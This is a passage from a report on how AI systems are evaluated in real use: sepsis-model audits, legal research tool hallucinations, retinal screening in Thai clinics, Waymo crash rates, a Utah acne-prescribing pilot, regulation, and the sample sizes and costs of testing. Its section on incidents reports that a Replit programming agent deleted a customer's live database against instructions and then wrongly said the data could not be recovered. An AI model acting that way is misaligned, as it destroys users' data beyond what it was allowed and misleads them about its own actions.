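GPT-4o is also an old model. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. It is uncertain how much this would help patients, because the panel already approved of most of the advice behind the red warnings, and the main problem there was that clinicians didn't act on it. A newer model could help more with problems that GPT-4o overlooked, such as a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy that it failed to warn a clinician about in the first study. Penda designed AI Consult to switch models easily, but the trial's estimate would not strictly apply after a switch.

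In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to May 2026. They note that many models do well on past patient data, but few have been both used for live decision support and studied for their effect on care.

These trials don't rank models either, because each compared care with one system to care without it. A trial that randomised clinicians between several models could rank them, but the differences between good models would probably be smaller than the effect of having the tool at all. A trial of 9,691 patients was too small to determine even that effect.

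## Records of systems already in use

Hospitals, law firms and cities often adopt a system years before anyone runs a trial of it, if anyone ever does, so evidence about its safety has to come from records of its use. In an outside audit, independent researchers measure a product's error rate on a known set of cases. Continuous monitoring counts both harmful events and total use, such as crashes and miles driven, which gives the rate of harm in everyday use. An incident report describes a single failure, usually without any count of how often the system worked, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

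### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the same measure as discrimination in the tests of agents, here shows how well the risk scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest. Chance level is again 0.5.

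In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan led by Andrew Wong tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how the two sides defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and didn't count alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. One of the researchers said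 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

Epic objected that the team had set the alert threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also pointed out that the model would have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases. It couldn't have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across every possible threshold.

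Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results for the sepsis model and arrived at 0.65. The results ran from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best was below the range Epic had reported. Developers' figures aren't always too high, though. For another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will get worse, the review found 0.79, and Epic had reported 0.80.

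Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The Michigan audit may not have prompted the revision, since Epic said it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, before the audit came out (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

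| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model is clearly better, and this time Epic's figures held up. But the risk score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%, although doctors may have needed less help with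 patients who were already so ill.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Neither audit measured whether patients did better. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A fairly inaccurate warning could have that effect if it made staff look at the right patients sooner.

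### Legal research tools

Lawyers pay for research tools that search a database of cases and statutes and have a language model write an answer from the results. The tools' makers advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating invented law. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products and graded the answers by hand. They had registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't later pick only the ones that made the products look bad.

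An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
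| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but their errors could be hard to spot. Westlaw's tool generated a statement that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real opinion by someone else.

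In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its rival and explained that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise covers whether the linked document exists, so the answer about the fictional judge would satisfy it.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two products, had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. In *AI on Trial*, the company fairly objected that this product wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. The researchers added the Westlaw tool once they had access. That tool also did worse than Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests, graded by lawyers, showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely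 ask.

A different mix of questions probably doesn't explain a fall from 90% to 42%, though it can change an average a great deal. The products did best on the oddest questions, which were based on a false premise, and worse on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice. Different grading standards may account for more of the gap.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools that survey the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while always answering yes would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions.

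The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. When Afane and colleagues corrected it, the measured accuracy of a research tool that some of them had helped build rose from 83% to 92%. They checked only that tool's apparent errors, so the commercial products' scores may also be too low.

AI tools did much better in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which used 200 research questions from law firms. Four products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. The lawyers may have lost points for short answers that left out something in the answer key. More importantly, companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one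 major company took part and then kept its results private. A company has an obvious reason to withhold a poor score, so the published scores can't be taken as typical of the market.

Such audits also go out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the Stanford test as a snapshot of a few products and notes that such studies appear slowly while the field changes fast. A law firm choosing a tool today would buy a different version from any in the 2024 table.

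### Eye screening in Thailand

An audit can show that a product does worse in use than its developer reported without showing why. Finding the reason usually requires watching people use it. Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. On stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, the system found 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while human graders found 74%. But that test used only images clear enough to grade.

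Beede and colleagues (2020) observed the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. Few of the clinics had a room they could darken, so patients' pupils often stayed too small for a good photograph. As a sensible precaution, the system rejected poor images instead of assessing them, including 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day's lost pay. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see nothing wrong in the picture.

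The system also ran on remote computers, so an image could take 60 to 90 seconds to upload on a slow connection. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist would review rejected images before anyone sent the patient away. In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the images. The false alarm rates were about the same. The laboratory result was therefore a fairly good guide to how well the system read usable photographs, but it did not measure how often the clinics would fail to produce them.

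### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. Its safety record is the clearest case in which people judge an AI system by harm per use instead of by a test score. Each mile counts as exposure to risk, and the crash rate is simply

$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{\text{number of crashes}}{\text{miles driven}}.$$

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in two crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. At the human rate there would have been about 13, so the reduction was 85%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo was reporting about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

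The human crash rate came from police records and traffic estimates. Kusano and colleagues left out motorways, where the taxis had carried few or no passengers, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police. Critics have questioned such adjustments, but the adjustments matter least for serious crashes, which rarely go unreported.

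It is hard to decide which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars with worse brakes. That average is the right comparison if Waymo replaces a typical trip, but a sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's results also come from particular cities and versions of its software, and may not apply to snow or fast roads.

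Waymo produced the analysis itself, but outsiders can check the list of crashes because American companies have to report such crashes to the government. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re looked at insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, it found two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. The claims data support the crash figures, though they don't come from an entirely independent source.

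Waymo's 127 million miles are far too few for a firm comparison of fatal crash rates, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In Austin, the school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to fix the problem.

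Few clinics could copy this method easily. They know how many patients' messages a system has sorted, but a wrong answer isn't obvious the way a car crash is. Someone would have to follow up with the patients or check a random sample of the messages to learn how many answers were wrong.

### Incidents without a rate

In July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,000 business executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. In 2024 reporters at The Markup found that a New York City chatbot meant to help business owners follow the law told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. Rabanser and colleagues cite the two cases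 as examples of the gap between test results and actual use.

One such case is enough to refute a claim that a failure can't happen. Others can also learn from it what to fix. After the deletion, Replit moved to separate customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on, and a hospital could take the same precaution without knowing how often agents delete data. But neither case helps to estimate how often such failures happen, because the reports don't include how many times Replit's agent left a database alone or how many correct answers the chatbot gave.

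Adding up many incidents doesn't solve the problem. If people use a system $N$ times, it fails with probability $p$, and a failure gets reported with probability $r$, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N\,p\,r.$$

Usually only $R$ is known. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase could mean that the tools got worse, that more people used them, or that judges and opposing lawyers got better at catching mistakes. If use and the detection rate both doubled, reports would quadruple with no change in the tools.

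The totals also vary by source. The tracker's figures imply 939 matters from before 2026, whereas Vals AI counted just over 370 in October 2025. Vals AI included only cases involving legal practitioners, and some older cases may have been discovered later.

Comparing products by their incidents is just as risky. Afane and colleagues note that most of the reported court cases involved general chatbots rather than specialised legal tools. This may be because the legal tools are safer, or because far more people use general chatbots, including people with no lawyer to check the result.

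Some failures are also much more likely than others to be reported. An invented precedent ends up in a public court file, where an opponent has a strong incentive to check it. If a system wrongly tells a patient that a symptom can wait, the patient may recover anyway, or get worse without anyone connecting it to the advice. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that people overlook plausible failures, which look like ordinary work and which organisations come to accept as normal. The paper doesn't estimate how common these failures are, and incident reports couldn't provide an estimate.

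A single report can also cover many failures. The public AI Incident Database lists the errors of Epic's first sepsis model as one incident, but in the Michigan audit, the model missed 1,709 cases at one health system in less than a year.

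## What a realistic evaluation requires

Incident reports come too late to help a hospital decide whether to start using a system. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant for its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant asks questions and then advises them to call an ambulance, come to the emergency department, see a doctor the same day, book a routine appointment or look after themselves at home. Patients currently phone a nurse, but nobody answers after midnight. The hospital expects 50,000 conversations a year, 2% of them emergencies. All the figures for this hospital are invented.

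### The use, the users and the cases

The evaluation starts with a written statement of who will use the assistant and for what. Without one, people treat evidence about one use as if it covered another. The hospital might decide that the assistant will advise adults about new symptoms, in English, and will refer anyone who is pregnant or suicidal directly to a person. Testers then know which cases to collect. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing in outsiders at this stage and points to a method from the Alan Turing Institute that begins with the groups a system is most likely to harm. Here those might be older patients and people who write English poorly.

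The test cases should come from the hospital's own patients, because a different mix of patients could give a different average. This is still rare in medical AI. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. In the same article, Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at Berkeley, suggests asking staff how they actually work, collecting the questions people put to a pilot version, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail.

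A random sample of 1,000 past enquiries would contain only about 20 emergencies. The hospital therefore adds 280 more from its emergency records, including some with misleading symptoms, such as a heart attack that felt like indigestion. Suppose the assistant misses 6 of the 300 emergencies (2%) and gives wrong advice in 98 of the 980 other cases (10%). Its overall error rate is 8.1%, but this doesn't estimate the error rate among real patients because the hospital chose the proportion of emergencies in the test. Applying the two rates separately to a year's patients gives about 20 missed emergencies and 4,900 other errors. The real number of missed emergencies would be lower if the ones the hospital added were unusually hard.

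### The whole system

Replaying old enquiries tests little more than the model. The next step is a silent trial, in which the assistant reads live messages but nurses answer them and nobody sees its advice. This can expose slow software and garbled input, but it can't show whether patients answer the assistant's questions or follow its advice. In the Oxford study, most of the right answers were lost during this interaction. Testing it requires patients to use the assistant, at first with a nurse who reads each conversation and corrects bad advice before the patient leaves the page. The evaluation should record what each patient does afterwards.

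The nurse is part of the system too. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review fails as a safeguard when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the AI. A nurse who catches every error in a quiet test may catch few when forty conversations are waiting, so the hospital should run the test at its normal workload.

### Harms, present practice and thresholds

Before testing, doctors, nurses and patients list the ways the assistant could go wrong and rank them by severity. Telling someone with a stroke to rest at home goes at the top. An unnecessary routine appointment goes near the bottom, but an unnecessary ambulance ranks higher because someone else may need it. The hospital uses the ranking to weight each error when it calculates expected loss. It should still count the worst errors separately, because the total can be low even when some of them occur.

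The hospital also needs to know how many emergencies its nurses miss. It could test them on the same cases as the assistant, under the usual time pressure. Better still, it could offer the assistant in randomly chosen weeks and compare how many patients arrive late with a serious condition in weeks with and without it. An assistant somewhat worse than a nurse might be worth having at night, when patients would otherwise get no advice, but not during the day.

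The hospital also has to decide beforehand what result would be good enough, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to find reasons to accept any result. It might require the whole 95% confidence interval for missed emergencies to lie below the nurses' 4%. Six misses in 300 emergencies give an interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the assistant narrowly fails, although its measured rate of 2% is half that of the nurses. The hospital then has to test more emergencies. Without a threshold, it would probably have called 2% a success. Benchmarks are little help in choosing the threshold because, as Schwartz and colleagues observe, people use them to set minimum scores, but they rarely define what would be adequate for a particular purpose.

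### Monitoring and retesting

After the system's release, the hospital checks whether patients who were told to stay at home turned up in an emergency department within a few days. It also phones a random sample of these patients, since some will have gone elsewhere and others will have stayed at home and got worse.

A new model, a reworded instruction or a redesigned screen can change the results. The hospital can use its own 1,280 cases as a private benchmark before every such change. If the updated assistant misses 15 of the 300 emergencies instead of 6, the hospital delays the update. A larger change, such as a new model, also calls for another supervised trial with patients.

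Staff behavior also changes with use. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each good answer adds a little trust, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The hospital can track how often nurses overrule the assistant. If they overrule it less often while its error rate stays the same, they have probably stopped checking its answers.

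### Where a static benchmark helps

The hospital can't run a supervised trial of every assistant if suppliers offer it twelve, each built on a different model. Public benchmarks could shorten the list in a day. A model that fails to recognise a stroke from a clear written description is unlikely to do better when a frightened patient describes half the symptoms, so the hospital can reasonably exclude models with low scores. Models with high scores still need further testing, because they may recognise a stroke from the written description but miss it in the patient's account.

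Even when a hospital uses benchmarks only to exclude models, the cut-off should be generous. Faulty answer keys and unsuitable software have made good models look bad, and a benchmark may lower a model's score for admitting that it needs more information. A hospital can reasonably drop a model that scores 55% when most score about 90%, but using the scores to choose between models at 88% and 91% would be close to picking at random. To choose among the remaining models, the hospital needs evidence from its own patients and staff.

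In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar recommend red teaming first, to discover how a product fails, and benchmarks once its makers know what to measure. They run organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they have an interest in the matter, but the advice is sensible for benchmarks a hospital builds itself, because the hospital can't write good test cases before it knows what goes wrong. A public exam is easy to consult, so it can come before red teaming.

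### Four proposals

Researchers who want to stop using benchmark scores as the main evidence disagree about what to use instead. Schwartz and colleagues want to measure "second-order" effects, the longer-term results of people using a system, whereas benchmarks measure only its immediate output, such as the assistant's advice. One second-order effect would be patients trusting that advice so much that they stop phoning about symptoms the assistant handles badly. Schwartz and colleagues propose red teaming to find failures and field tests with ordinary users to see how common those failures are. They leave the analysis of the resulting data for future work, so a hospital would know what to collect but get little help in reaching a decision.

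Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, concentrate on individual people. They collected 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which benchmark results and usefulness came apart, and sorted the causes into three groups. Developers had measured something convenient in place of what mattered, had measured it only once, or had hidden badly served groups in an average. Their remedy is to measure utility, the change in what a person can do because of the system:

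$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}.$$

Here $C$ is a list of measurements for one kind of user with one goal, such as how often night-time patients choose the right level of care. The "before" figure can be the person's ability before using the system or without it at the same moment. The choice matters for the hospital's nurses, who might make better decisions with the assistant but, after a year of relying on it, worse ones when it is out of order.

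Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a firm about to give 5,000 engineers a programming assistant because it scores well on tests and speeds up work by 32%. They would measure the effect separately for junior engineers, senior engineers, security staff, managers and the firm's customers. They allow a weighted total at the end, but call aggregation "itself a form of concealment". Their cases can't show how often benchmarks are misleading, because they chose cases where something had gone wrong. They suggest simulated users as one tool, but the simulated patients in the Oxford study predicted real patients' results poorly.

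Angela Aristidou, who studies organisations at University College London, proposes evaluating teams of people and AI in the places where they work. At the hospital, this would mean testing the nurses and the assistant together. A less accurate assistant whose mistakes nurses easily notice could then score higher than a more accurate one whose mistakes look plausible.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways. The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is safe for adults with new symptoms. That claim would depend on narrower ones: that the assistant misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do, that patients understand its advice, and that they can reach someone when it breaks down. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence,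 and a benchmark score would support at most a small part of the first. Kasneci and Kasneci add that safety cases should include measurements taken over time in realistic working conditions. In England, health service standards have long required safety cases from both the makers of health software and the organisations that adopt it.

The first three proposals are about what to measure, while a safety case sets out why the measurements justify a decision. It makes unsupported claims easy to see, but it can also become a formality for a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital should have someone outside the project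 try to refute its safety case.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A staged release gives a system more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah began one on 5 October 2026 with Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments.

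ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, a doctor checks a sample each week. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the second stage ends with the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, quoted in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, said it covers roughly the next 500 patients.

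The number of cases needed to detect an error depends on how common the error is. If a serious error occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ cases is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
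| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Checking the first 100 patients would very probably expose a system that often makes dangerous choices, but would usually miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. Checking 500 gives only a 39% chance of seeing such an error, and checking 600 raises that to 45%. Even if 500 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 120 errors among 20,000 later patients.

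The weekly sample adds little information about rare errors. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affects one in a thousand will turn up on average once every 50 weeks, or about once during the year-long pilot.

These figures also hold only if the doctor recognises every error. Doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, but a reviewer who sees only the same photographs and answers as the AI can't tell if a patient forgot to mention that she is pregnant. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may catch side effects and treatments that don't work. But the pilot has no comparison group, so it won't show whether patients do better than they would have with a dermatologist or a cream from the pharmacy.

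Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A disagreement could be about two equally good creams or about a prescription that would hurt someone, so a realistic evaluation needs to sort the disagreements by severity.

Another Utah pilot set pass marks in advance. To pass, the AI had to make decisions that doctors agreed with in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The Utah Department of Commerce also required random monthly checks after that. The first stage allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass it by chance about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail it by chance about one time in nine. The second stage is stricter, and a fixed rule with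 known error rates is still far better than no rule.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the arrangement with Nolla is not a state endorsement. The company cannot disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, and it may give state-approved auditors anonymised data to check. The state also receives monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes the company has observed.

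This design is reasonable for acne, because a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage and a doctor who spots the mistake the next day can usually correct it. The hospital could copy the first stage for its assistant, but not the second, because a review the next day would come too late for a patient having a heart attack.

### What regulators require or advise

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making this list law. It classifies emergency patient triage as high-risk, so it would probably cover the hospital's assistant. Makers of high-risk systems must test them before release, using measures and thresholds they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. They must also provide for human oversight, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

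Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament approved a delay in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June. The new date for listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety laws have until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026.

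In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so the hospital's supplier might need the FDA's permission before release. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries. Non-binding guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 lets a maker submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025, also non-binding, advises makers to report results for separate groups of patients and to plan for monitoring.

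A state can't waive these federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another American agency, only gives advice. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 recommends testing systems before release and regularly during use, under conditions similar to those where they will operate. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI warns that passing a profession's licensing exam doesn't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession.

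### The cost of waiting

All this takes time, and patients may be worse off in the meantime. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, justified the acne pilot to KSL by pointing to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. The state had made a similar argument for an earlier pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that officials hoped to prevent gaps in treatment, particularly in rural areas. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is harmed by the lack of such a system, but safety tests don't measure that harm. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay has only given Brussels more time.

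Others think Utah went too fast. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot and complaining that the state had not consulted the board. The state did involve board members in the acne pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The incidents reported so far seem mild, ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

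The hospital can put rough numbers on the trade-off. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant would cut missed emergencies from 40 a year to 20, and a 30% chance that it would raise them to 60. Over five years:

| Policy | Expected reduction in missed emergencies |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once and keep it regardless | 40 |
| Test for six months, then adopt only if it is better | 63 |
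| Test for three years, then adopt only if it is better | 28 |
| Adopt at once and withdraw it after six months if it is worse | 67 |

Six months of testing is well worth the delay, but three years does more harm than not testing at all. Adopting the system immediately and monitoring it well gives the best result, but that depends on the hospital hearing about every missed emergency and noticing within six months that it has missed 30 instead of the usual 20, a difference that chance alone could occasionally produce. If the hospital can't count on that, testing first is safer.

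The hospital could start by offering the assistant only at night, when people would otherwise get no advice, and pay one nurse to read every conversation in which the assistant's advice is to stay at home.

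## What realistic evaluation costs and how well it can be repeated

The hospital pays a nurse to read every stay-at-home conversation, and its managers will eventually want to know whether they can stop. That depends on how rare the assistant's serious mistakes are, and measuring the rate of a rare mistake takes a large number of cases.

### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose the nurse reads $n$ conversations and finds no serious mistake. If the assistant makes one in a share $p$ of conversations, independently, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

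$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no mistakes in 250 cases, the size of a typical BIG-Bench Hard task, gives a bound of 1.2%. The hospital's 50,000 conversations a year could still include up to 600 serious mistakes. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the nurse would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a mistake. If one turned up, the total needed would rise to about 47,000.

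Missed emergencies are harder to rule out, because the hospital sees only about 1,000 emergencies a year. It would need three years of emergencies, all handled correctly, to put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate.

The rule applies only to independent cases drawn from actual use. A perfect score on 250 exam questions puts an upper bound on the error rate only for similar exam questions. Testing 250 variations on the same five patients may provide little more information than testing five cases.

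Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death before one could say with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, less than half that distance. Its evidence on injuries is much stronger because human drivers cause far more injuries than deaths, so a difference shows up sooner.

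### Detecting a small improvement

A trial that compares two groups needs even more cases when the difference between them is small. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate of the two groups and $d$ is the difference between them. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial needs $16 \times 0.019 \times 0.981 / 0.002^2$, or about 75,000 patients per group. Such a fall would be worth having, since it would prevent 2,000 failures in a million visits.

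The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was designed to detect a much larger fall, from 2% to 1%. The formula gives only about 2,400 patients per group for a fall of that size. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their number by 1.5 to allow for clustering, added a margin for patients they might lose touch with, and set a target of 9,000 patients in all.

With the same allowance for clustering, detecting the smaller fall would take about 225,000 patients and about 2,500 clinicians, compared with 103 clinicians in the trial. That allowance, a multiplier of 1.5, assumes about 90 patients per clinician and would have to rise if each clinician saw more.

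The trial's estimate of more than 100,000 patients, which two outside academics calculated while the trial was under way, was for a different outcome, hospital admission or death. The formula gives a similar answer. About 0.37% of patients in the comparison group died or went to hospital, so detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 61,000 patients per group. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

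### What evaluations have cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives typical costs for the tests on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The table combines these with figures from the Oxford and Kenyan studies and leaves out researchers' salaries.

| Evaluation | Size | Direct cost | Time |
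|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a static benchmark (2022) | One model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in fees | Large open models: about 3 to 22 days on eight processors |
| τ-bench airline | One agent, 50 tasks, one run | Median $22, maximum $180 | Not published |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 tasks, one run | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Not published |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 | Hours on hundreds of machines, weeks on one |
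| The same with eight runs | 9 models, 9 benchmarks | About $320,000 | Not yet done |
| Oxford study | 1,298 participants | About £2,900 in payments | 8 weeks to collect data |
| Kenyan trial | 9,691 patients | Total not published; about $190 for the model | 12 weeks to enrol, 2 weeks to follow up |

Static tests used to be cheap. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis once spent $109 to test GPT-4o. The Decoder put the cost of a full run of the firm's index on Claude Fable 5 at $9,940. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer index includes long office and programming tasks, but they help explain why few outsiders check such scores. The Oxford team paid its participants, in total, less than half of the $9,940.

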